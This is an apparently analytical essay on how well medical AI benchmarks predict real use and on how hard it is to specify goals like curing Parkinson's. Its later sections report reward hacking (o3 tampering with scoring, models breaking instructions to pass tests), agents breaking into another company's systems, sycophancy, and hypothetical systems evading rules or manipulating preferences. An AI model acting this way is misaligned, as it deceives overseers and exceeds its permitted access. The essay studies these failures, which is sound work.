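The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, since results from those with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. Two such tests can still both be accurate if they measure different faults. For example, one test of bias could check whether a model uses racial slurs and another whether it gives worse career advice to women, and a model could pass the first and fail the second.

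The accuracy score from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is the clearest case of a misleading label. One BBQ question is who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. The models' ranks on this score agreed more closely with their ranks on reasoning tests than with their ranks on other bias tests. Yet this score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

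The format of a test also affected the rankings. When Desai and colleagues used both format and label to predict how well two benchmarks would agree, a shared format had about twice as much effect as a shared label. The company should therefore compare its multiple-choice questions with a Parkinson's test in another format, such as written answers that neurologists grade. Otherwise the two tests might agree only because both are multiple-choice.

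Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a strong model's scores on everything. A Parkinson's score that mostly reflects general ability still has some value, because a generally stronger model may well give better medical advice. But a hospital would learn little from it that it couldn't learn from any other capability test.

### A trial with members of the public

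The most important check is predictive validity, or whether the score predicts results in use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this unusually directly for medical advice. Andrew Bean was also the first author of the review of 445 benchmarks.

The trial used ten invented scenarios in which someone at home has to decide what to do about a health problem, such as a sudden severe headache. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right action among five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

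The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model, either GPT‑4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing an action in each and naming the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

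They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a human user.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Chose the right action when alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. In every group they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

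The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of cases when they were given the whole scenario, so they often did not receive the facts they needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. Participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Participants lost more information between the conversation and their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The models also sometimes gave inconsistent advice. When two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly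 told to seek emergency care.

The comparison of how well participants and models identified medical conditions may be slightly unfair. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants wrote short ones. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, and the gap was smaller there, with the models averaging 56% when working alone. The participants were also imagining the symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe them more fully or less clearly.

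### What exam questions and simulated patients failed to predict

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well a benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical licensing questions, and compared each model's score with the results of the participants who used that model. The MedQA score was higher than the participants' rate of choosing the right action in 26 of 30 comparisons, and higher than their rate of naming a relevant condition in all 30. In several cases, the MedQA score was above 80% while the participant result was below 20%. MedQA scores and participant results were largely uncorrelated.

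Some of these exam scores are based on very few questions, only six for tinnitus and ten for the bleed around the brain, so chance alone would weaken the correlation. The trial also tested only three models. It shows that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results with users, but it can't show whether a hospital choosing among 20 models would do badly to pick the top scorer.

Simulated patients are a cheaper alternative to human participants. The researchers had GPT‑4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time, well above the human results. They also behaved much more uniformly than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. How often they named a relevant condition was unrelated to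 how often the human participants did.

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found a similar gap. Of these, 21 tested knowledge, 15 tested something closer to practice, and three did both. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests but about 45–69% on the practice tests. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

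Gong and colleagues' conclusion is probably right, but these percentages are poor evidence for it. A score of 60% on HealthBench is a share of rubric points, so it isn't directly comparable to 85% on a multiple-choice exam. The practice-based tests may also be harder. A study they cite is more convincing because it compared two ways of presenting cases. Models reached the right diagnosis 82% of the time from a written case summary, but only 62.7% when they had to get the facts through a conversation.

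Adding conversations to a benchmark may not be enough to make its score predict use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that the gap between scores and use comes more from unstated assumptions about how people will use a system than from bad design, and that no benchmark can settle some of these assumptions. The simulated patients support this, since they made the test more realistic but still misrepresented human users.

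### Newer models and more expert users

All three models in the UK trial date from 2024. The closest thing to a repeat is *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China that compares a language model with ordinary internet search. The trial registry lists it as completed. Most other recent studies differ from the UK trial in some important way, so they can't confirm or overturn it.

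Some studies have tested newer models without users. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 short cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model, o1‑mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergency cases. Models like these could mislead even a user who described every symptom perfectly.

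Results with trained users are more encouraging. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which symptoms to mention. They also had more to gain, since none of those without a model correctly diagnosed one of the cases, a rare disease of the blood vessels. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that meta-analyses published that year found that doctors with a language model do better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the benefit varies and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

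Doctors can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) followed 46 doctors through 736 decisions, first without a model and then with one. Doctors who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time, and doctors who were right kept their answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong. Both figures depended heavily on whether the doctor thought a source cited by the model supported its answer. When they thought one did, doctors adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise.

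The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because a doctor who already found the answer convincing might have been quicker to judge that a source supported it. But a benchmark that scores only the model's answers would not measure the effect. A company could add citations that make doctors more likely to follow the model's advice, good or bad, without changing its score.

TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a 2025 study in which 98 patients talked to Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, before an urgent appointment. The clinicians who monitored the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they found one hallucination and had to clarify five cases. AMIE asks patients about their symptoms, which should help with the incomplete descriptions that hampered the UK participants. However, all 98 patients then saw a doctor,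 so the study didn't test what they would have decided by themselves.

A system's usefulness depends on who uses it, so the Parkinson's company would have to test its claim on family doctors. It could give several systems with different scores to randomly chosen groups of doctors, give another group no system, and ask all of them to manage the same cases. The researchers should judge whether the decisions were good for the patient, because measuring only agreement with specialists left Watson for Oncology's value unclear. If doctors with the higher-scoring systems made better decisions, the company would have good evidence for its claim about doctors, but no evidence about patients who use the system alone.

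### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark can also mislead when some of its official answers are wrong. If 18 of the 300 Parkinson's answers are wrong, a system that gets every question right will score only 94%. A system that scores 290 must have given at least eight of the wrong answers, which suggests that it has memorised the answer key or learned the same mistakes. These errors could easily decide which strong system ranks first, though they make little difference to the ranking of weak ones.

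Even experts with plenty of time make such errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems at launch to 43.

Mathematicians can agree on the right answer once someone points out a mistake, but a medical answer can also go out of date. A system with current knowledge would then lose points that one with older knowledge would get. The company could ask two neurologists to answer every question without seeing the key, and recheck any question where several strong systems agree on an answer that differs from the key. Whenever it changes an answer, it should give the set a new version number and rescore the old systems.

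### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen quickly. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT‑6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

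Desai and colleagues tested for saturation by measuring the gap between the best model and the middle one on a scale from 0 to 1, and excluded any benchmark where the gap was below 0.05. A buyer can do a similar check with a list of published scores. If two systems get 97% and 96% on the Parkinson's set, they differ by three questions, which could easily be due to chance or a few mistakes in the answer key.

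Systems can saturate a benchmark without mastering the wider subject. Models now do extremely well on medical licensing questions, but the UK participants still got poor results from models that mostly passed the same kind of exam. A saturated benchmark can still serve as a minimum requirement. If an update lowered a system's score on the Parkinson's set from 97% to 85%, the developer would know at once that something had gone wrong.

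### When a narrow benchmark is good enough

Benchmarks have problems, but user trials can't fully replace them. In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, Adam Mahdi, a senior researcher on both the UK trial and the review of 445 benchmarks, compares testing with real users to the clinical trials that new medicines have to pass. The comparison is good for safety, but a medicine stays the same for decades, while a developer may replace a language model within months. The UK trial finished collecting data in October 2024, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, people had moved on to newer models.

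A benchmark can give a developer results the same day. Gong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are also cheap, that other people can repeat them, and that they test every system on the same questions. IBM's engineers could not have compared thousands of changes to Watson if each comparison had needed a televised match. Some user trials are affordable too. The UK researchers collected their data in less than eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, though the staff and doctors will have cost far more. A company that sells medical advice to millions of people could afford to repeat such a trial for each major release.

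Benchmarks also let people measure progress on a fixed set of problems instead of arguing over impressive examples. Some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier could be due to the corrected problems, but it is much too large for that to be the main reason. AI systems became far better at solving hard mathematics problems with checkable answers.

A narrow benchmark is most trustworthy when the user needs only the answer, as with a mathematics problem or the predicted structure of a protein, because little can go wrong between the answer and its use. The developer also has to keep the test questions out of training, and the questions have to resemble those that people will ask. For example, a pharmacy might want a program that warns when a prescription contains a drug that is dangerous for someone with Parkinson's. The program's score on a random sample of real prescriptions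 with carefully checked answers would be a good prediction of how many dangerous drugs it would catch.

The score would predict less well how many patients the warnings would protect, because a pharmacist who sees 50 warnings a day may start to ignore them. For a system that advises patients directly, a low score on the Parkinson's set is more informative than a high one. A system that can't identify the dangerous nausea drugs can't reliably warn anyone about them, but a system that can identify them may still have no information that the patient is taking one.

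## Writing down a goal such as curing a disease

A pharmacy can state exactly what it wants from a program that warns about dangerous drugs, but the goal of curing Parkinson's disease is much harder to state. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical team that asks an advanced system for a plan to find a cure. The team might approve a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, and reject a plan to build robotic laboratories everywhere, which would run experiments quickly but badly damage the biosphere. Both plans could lead to a cure, but the team wants a cure "without doing anything drastic", and nobody knows how to write that phrase as a formula.

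Taylor and colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. Some of the research they propose would help people state goals more accurately. The rest aims at error tolerance, their term for limiting the harm a system does when its stated goal is wrong.

Most examples in this debate involve an imaginary system that is far more capable than today's and free to act in the world. They are poor predictions of what a current knowledge system would do, but they are good for finding gaps in a goal, much as imagining a dishonest partner helps a lawyer find gaps in a contract.

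### Four wordings and what they permit

Suppose the team first asks for the smallest possible number of people with Parkinson's disease. Killing the patients would achieve this. Scott Alexander gives a similar example about cancer in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). His imaginary system judges plans by how much cancer is left, how quickly they work and how likely they are to succeed, and launching the world's nuclear missiles beats medical research on all three. Less violent plans, such as tightening the criteria for a diagnosis or making patients wait longer to see a neurologist, could lower the official count without reducing the number of people who are ill.

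The team could instead ask for the mildest possible symptoms among living patients, but a treatment could score well on this goal without slowing the disease. Heavy sedation would, because Parkinson's tremor usually stops during sleep. Large doses of levodopa would too, because they improve movement now, even though they raise the risk of involuntary movements later.

"Find a cure as fast as possible" is closer to what the team wants. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell applies this wording to cancer, which kills someone every 3.5 seconds, so asking for speed seems humane. Within hours, his imaginary system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. The equivalent for Parkinson's would be to give the disease to healthy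 people, which would be quicker than waiting for enough patients in the earliest stage.

Adding "without causing any deaths" might not prevent even this, because people can live with Parkinson's for decades. Causing a death is also hard to define. Alexander points out that a system with a rule against killing could release a deadly virus and argue that the virus did the killing. A stricter rule against causing anyone to die might forbid the cure itself, since one of the million people it saves will probably go on to murder someone. A Parkinson's team would have a more ordinary version of this problem, because most patients are elderly and some will die during any large trial whatever the drug does.

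### What counts as cured, and who decides

These wordings also leave open what a cure is. A drug that halts Parkinson's would be nearly a cure for someone diagnosed last week, but someone who has had the disease for twenty years might still be unable to walk. Doctors could also disagree about whether a woman is cured if she has to take a daily pill to stay free of symptoms.

The goal must also specify how to weigh a safe plan against an ambitious one. Alexander compares a line of research that is very likely to cure 50% of cancers with one that is moderately likely to cure 90%. If "very likely" means a 90% chance and "moderately likely" means 50%, both would cure 45% of cancers on average. A system that maximises the average would rank them equally, but a government that wants to be sure of some progress would choose the first.

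Preferences differ between people, and a person's preferences can change. A man might accept risky brain surgery at 50 for a chance to keep working, then refuse the same operation at 75. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person's current preferences, their later ones or some average of the two, and leaves the question open.

Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company you.com, expects these choices to lead to a new profession, which he calls reward engineering in *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges, we need to define what 'solved' means* (2026). Its members would understand AI, the subject at hand and enough philosophy to see the trade-offs. He would make rules for each industry as AI begins to affect people there, without first defining every goal in the abstract. This seems right for medicine, where patients and doctors can agree on the aim of a trial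 before there is general agreement on what health is. But being good at finding gaps in a goal gives an expert no special authority to decide whether young patients should come before old ones.

### Why patching the goal fails

When a goal permits something terrible, the natural response is to add a rule against it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car. The car drives at 180 miles per hour if it is told only to reach the airport as fast as possible. If it must also obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic to maintain its maximum speed, and may push other cars aside at the terminal. With enough added rules, it drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry.

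Patching can work. Russell says it can for driving, because a car has only local effects and its makers can find most faults in simulators or in tests with a human driver ready to take over. He thinks it would fail for a very capable system that affects the whole world, because nobody can simulate the world or restart it.

People also tend to forbid only what they can imagine. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone uses a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building. If they rule out blowing up the building, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. No human rescuer would consider either method, so the wisher would have no reason to mention them.

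Alexander adds that a rule against killing doesn't change the system's original goal. If killing everyone would have earned the highest score without the rule, it still would with it, so the system would do better by finding a way around the rule than by inventing medicines. It might remove the rule from its own program or, if another rule forbids that, build a copy of itself without the rule.

### When an objective leaves something out

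Russell gave a general reason for these failures in a 2014 passage that Taylor and colleagues quote. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell turned this observation into a theorem. They describe the state of the world as a list of attributes, such as cures, safety and low cost, and make four assumptions.

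- People value every attribute, and more of one is always better if the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, and improving any attribute uses some of them.
- The system's objective rises with each attribute it includes, but leaves out at least one that people value.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

If the system keeps improving its score until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If safety is omitted, for example, then as long as it is above its minimum, the system can raise its score by moving resources from safety to something the score measures.

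Suppose a research programme has 12 units of effort to divide among finding cures ($c$), keeping patients safe ($s$) and keeping costs down ($k$). Its true value to people is

$$V = \sqrt{c} + \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{k}.$$

Square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit of effort spent on safety is worth more than the fifth. The programme starts at (2, 5, 5), and a system credited only for cures takes effort equally from the other two.

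| Cures | Safety | Low cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 5.91 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.16 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |

Moving the first two units to cures improves the programme, because it had been neglecting cures. Moving more lowers its value, and once cures have about 6.3 units, the programme is worse than when it started. A developer who tested the system early would see real improvement and might conclude that the objective was sound.

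If the developer adds safety to the objective but still leaves out cost, the system ends at (6, 6, 0), with a value of 4.90. This is much better than 3.46 but still worse than doing nothing, so this sensible patch doesn't make the system worth using.

The loss in this example is limited because effort can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that true value can fall below any level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough and no amount of the other attributes can make up for unlimited losses in it. Mathematically, for any chosen level of value, the attainable states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. This seems to describe medicine, since no number of cures would make up for unlimited harm to patients.

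The theorem covers only attributes that compete for resources, but a Parkinson's cure would also give relatives who care for patients more free time, even if the objective never mentioned it. Real systems also stop well before the extreme. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every incomplete objective does harm, but it is a reason to be more careful as optimisation gets stronger. In Socher's own research, an AI system designed tax policies to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. He notes that it could have done this while destroying the environment, but the experiment took place in a simulated economy, so nobody was hurt.

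### What contracts leave unsaid

People also work from incomplete instructions, usually without disaster. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective with an employment contract. No contract covers everything that could happen, because the parties can't foresee it all and writing down what they can foresee takes time. If a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room and someone puts a vase in the way, the worker walks around the vase. The contract doesn't mention vases, but custom and the law fill in much of what it leaves out, whereas a robot rewarded for each box has only the reward to guide it.

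A contract with a company to find a Parkinson's drug does not need a clause against infecting passers-by. If the company did something nearly as bad that the contract did not mention, a court could decide what the parties must have meant. The comparison with contracts suggests that developers should spend less effort on writing a complete objective, which is probably impossible, and more on giving systems access to the norms that fill the gaps.

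Economists have also shown that if an employer pays generously for the duty that is easiest to measure, workers neglect their other duties, and a flat wage can produce better work overall. In the example with 12 units, a reward for cures alone likewise leads to neglect of safety.

The comparison has limits. Courts mostly act after the damage is done, and they rely on people fearing fines, prison or a bad reputation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell notes that the AI case is easier in one way, because a machine has no interests of its own to set against its employer's. But without such interests, it also has no reason to fear those penalties.

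### Penalties for side effects

If people can't list every harm, they could penalise large changes of any kind. One proposal that Taylor and colleagues describe compares the world after the system carries out a plan $\pi$ with the world after it does nothing, written $\varnothing$. The system then maximises

$$R(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\pi, \varnothing),$$

where $R$ is its reward for the goal, $D$ is the predicted difference between the two worlds in a few key features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts. Covering the world in laboratories would change it a great deal, so the plan would lose many points without anyone having thought to forbid it.

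Such a penalty also counts the changes that success brings. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that builds a house for someone under this penalty. Living there could change the owner's career and the local economy, so the system might score better by building the house and keeping the owner out. A Parkinson's system could similarly find a cure and withhold it, since a cure that reached patients would change millions of lives. If $\lambda$ were high enough, the system would do nothing.

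They suggest exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal, such as the owner's better life. But this would also exempt the later collapse of a badly built house, or a drug's harmful effects twenty years later. The system would still lose points for acceptable effects that come before the goal is achieved, such as spending money on materials. If the system could predict its effects, asking people about them would help separate the good from the bad.

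In the example with 12 units, all the units are already in use at (2, 5, 5), so a system that may not reduce safety or raise costs can't do anything. This strict limit prevents the fall to 3.46, but it also prevents the improvement to 6.

### Systems that don't try too hard

Someone who wants a cure for Parkinson's doesn't want every resource on Earth devoted to finding it. Taylor and colleagues use the term "mild optimisation" for pursuing a goal well enough without pushing it to the extreme.

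A goal with a clear end can still be unsafe. Alexander considers a request for the first hundred digits of pi safer than a request for as many digits as possible in a year. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a system asked for exactly 1,000 paperclips could still use everything available to make sure it had counted them correctly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a system should accept any plan that is good enough, for example one with a 99.9% chance of producing the required number of paperclips. But Bostrom acknowledges that the first plan the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which easily meets that standard.

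Jessica Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. It starts from a range of possible actions, each with some probability, ranks them by how likely they are to succeed, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, such as the top 1%.

Suppose the range is 1,000 plans that Parkinson's researchers might ordinarily propose, all equally likely. The top-ranked plan would be disastrous, but nobody has noticed. A system that picks the top plan will choose it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it chooses the disastrous one 1% of the time. With $q = 1\%$, it picks from the best ten, and the risk rises to 10%.

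No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original range. If harm can't be negative, it follows that

$$\text{expected harm from the quantilizer} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm from a random plan}.$$

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, so it is a better guarantee than a list of forbidden actions.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the starting range. Taylor and colleagues consider choosing this range the main problem, because a random action from it has to be safe and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. Ordinary research proposals may be fairly safe, but if only one in a million would lead to a cure, nearly all of the top 1% would fail. To have an even chance of picking that proposal, the quantilizer would have to choose at random between the top two in a million. The guarantee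 would then allow up to 500,000 times the harm of a random proposal, so it would offer little protection.

The risk also accumulates with repeated use. If each of 100 independent choices carries a 1% risk of disaster, the risk of at least one disaster is 63%. Quantilizers therefore suit problems where people already have decent solutions and want one of the better ones. Choosing next year's trials from a list of respectable proposals is one such problem, but curing the disease may not be.

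### Keeping to typical examples

Another way to avoid extreme plans is to give the system a cautious idea of what the goal includes, which Taylor and colleagues call a conservative concept. In their example, a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If asked to make one cheaply, it might produce a tiny screwdriver that technically passes its test, but they would prefer a fairly average one.

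A simple rule for "screwdriver" accepts odd cases like the tiny one, while a rule that is too strict accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the examples. It is also unsafe to make whatever object the system most confidently labels a screwdriver. Such systems are often confidently wrong about strange objects, and searching for the most confident label tends to find those objects. Another method trains one program to make objects and a second to tell them apart from real examples. But the second might reject a good screwdriver because the first couldn't match the exact shade of paint.

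A Parkinson's system could learn the concept of an acceptable treatment from past treatments that regulators approved or rejected. It would then be unlikely to suggest sedating everyone. But it might also reject the first treatment to replace lost brain cells, because no approved treatment looked like it. Such a system would have trouble finding a cure if the cure had to be unlike past treatments. Taylor and colleagues aren't sure there is a natural middle ground between concepts that are too simple and too strict.

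A developer could require a system to be conservative about only some parts of its plan. For example, the developer might allow any new molecule but insist on ordinary trial methods, with volunteers, informed consent and independent safety reviews. This would rule out Russell's tumour experiment but still allow a new kind of drug. Someone still has to choose which features must stay ordinary, and could leave out an important one.

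### Systems that are unsure of the goal

Russell would stop giving machines fixed goals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do, including their requests and commands. A machine asked to cure Parkinson's would learn that people want a cure, but it would not conclude that a cure is all they want.

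Researchers study this idea with assistance games. In the simplest version, a robot has to maximise how much the outcome is worth to a person, but only the person knows what each outcome is worth. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and revises the probabilities as it watches and listens to the person.

Such a robot has a reason to ask before acting. Let $U$ be the value of a plan to the person, with 0 for dropping the plan. If the person knows $U$ and will stop any plan that is worth less than nothing, then

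$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\, 0),$$

where $E$ is the average over what the robot considers possible. The left side is the value of asking, and the right side is the value of the robot's best decision without asking.

Suppose a system is considering a trial of a new brain operation. It assigns an 80% chance to patients valuing the trial at +10 and a 20% chance to their valuing it at −30. Going ahead without asking them is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$ on average. Asking first is worth 8, because the patients would refuse in the bad case. The system should ask unless asking itself lowers the value by more than 6. If it were certain that the value was +10, asking would gain nothing, so a system that is too sure of the goal has no reason to consult anyone. The same reasoning gives an uncertain system a reason to let people switch it off.

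This advantage depends on people giving good answers. If the patients judge both good and bad trials correctly with probability $r$, asking has an expected value of $14r - 6$. When $r$ is below about 57%, going ahead without asking has a higher expected value. People often make choices that don't reflect what they want. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing move, and a machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would infer that the player wanted to lose.

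The system's starting beliefs also matter. Russell's result that such a robot is never worse than useless depends on assumptions about these beliefs. For example, if a system starts out certain that patients do not value their independence, no amount of evidence will change its estimate.

The system also has to detect when it should request clarification. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about an army's neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. It should have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and requested clarification about them. Similarly, if a system working on Parkinson's has only been given trials whose patients gave consent, its examples don't show whether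 consent matters. A person would ask, but the small language models that Moon tested were poor at detecting when they lacked the answer even to a trivia question.

A very capable system might also change people's preferences instead of serving them. Alexander imagines telling a system to cure cancer in the way its programmer wants. Persuading the programmer to want something easier could be quicker than finding a cure. Russell worries that a machine could gradually shape people's preferences until they are easy to satisfy. The GPT‑4o update that flattered its users had already shown that people can approve of responses that don't benefit them.

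Even with these weaknesses, uncertainty is the most promising of the four remedies for a broad goal, because it gives people a chance to correct mistakes they didn't foresee. A side-effect penalty or a quantilizer mostly limits the damage. In practice, a research system could search through millions of molecules without interruption and pause only at the few decisions that involve patients or large sums of money. But the system or its developers would have to identify those decisions correctly.

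### Whether language models already understand

These stories may seem old-fashioned to anyone who uses a current language model. If asked to cure Parkinson's as fast as possible, a good model will write about drug targets and clinical trials, and can explain why sedating the patients would miss the point. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an early version of this objection. He thought no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people.

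Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that a machine may fully understand the problems but give them no weight, because its objective doesn't include them. Alexander makes the same point with contraception. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce, but they use condoms anyway. *Using computers to find a cure* argues that even if a system had a detailed model of a speaker, down to the thoughts behind the words "cure cancer", somebody would still have to turn that model into a goal.

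This reply is right about machines with a fixed goal, but it applies only partly to language models. Human writing and human ratings shape the training objective itself, so it includes some common sense. Developers don't program in "cure cancer" and then add an understanding of people separately. How much common sense the objective includes depends on what the training rewards.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Experts approved most of the criteria that a language model wrote for Goel and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence that the research systems they tested cheated by looking at test answers. Clearer instructions can also help. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models programming tasks in which the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking those instructions. Models often did so, but stricter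 wording, which they had to understand in order to follow, sharply reduced the cheating on simpler tasks.

By contrast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with the scoring of some programming tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of these solutions followed the user's intentions, and o3 said no every time. It understood what the user wanted but hadn't used that understanding to decide what to do. Most submissions in Lee and colleagues' study also failed the integrity test, although the agents had seen its conditions in advance. METR also found that in July 2026, OpenAI agents went far outside their task during an evaluation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

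These results show that a model can describe what a person wants and still do something else. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because researchers tend to choose tasks where cheating is possible and easy to detect. Models seem most likely to ignore intent on long tasks with an automatic score, where training has rewarded the score many times. A search for a Parkinson's cure would probably be such a task, with thousands of steps and a score for each promising molecule.

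Language models have made the stranger failures less likely. If someone asks a current model for a treatment plan, the main danger is a persuasive proposal that wouldn't work, like the six-week trial that earned full marks under its rubric. Before the work begins, a team can also ask the model for plans that would satisfy the wording of the goal but horrify the people who wrote it. Within seconds, it might well suggest sedation or looser diagnostic rules. The list would be incomplete, so the team would still need to control anything that affects patients, perhaps by letting the system only answer questions.

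## Asking for an answer instead of the outcome

A Parkinson's team could ask its system only for a plan to cure the disease, and leave doctors and drug companies to carry it out. If the plan were to sedate every patient, the team could reject it. The exact wording of the goal would then matter less, since a bad plan harms nobody until someone acts on it.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions, which they called oracles. An oracle can still have an objective, such as a reward for each accurate answer. In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a system with no objective, which he called a tool.

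### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed with the institute that very capable agents would be dangerous, but thought nobody needed to build them. In his terms, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the steps involved and other actions that would also do well.

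Karnofsky's example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose. The program may misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception from a program that only calculates and displays. He thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants anything.

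He also thought that nearly all software could work this way. Watson was an agent on *Jeopardy!* because it buzzed in and placed bets, but IBM could just as easily have set it to display its top candidate answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky's argument works well for software that chooses an answer and presents it in separate steps. Programmers wrote the part of Google Maps that draws the route, and they didn't keep adjusting the map's colours to make drivers follow the route. But a language model learns both steps in the same training, often from the same reward.

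### Armstrong's reply about summaries

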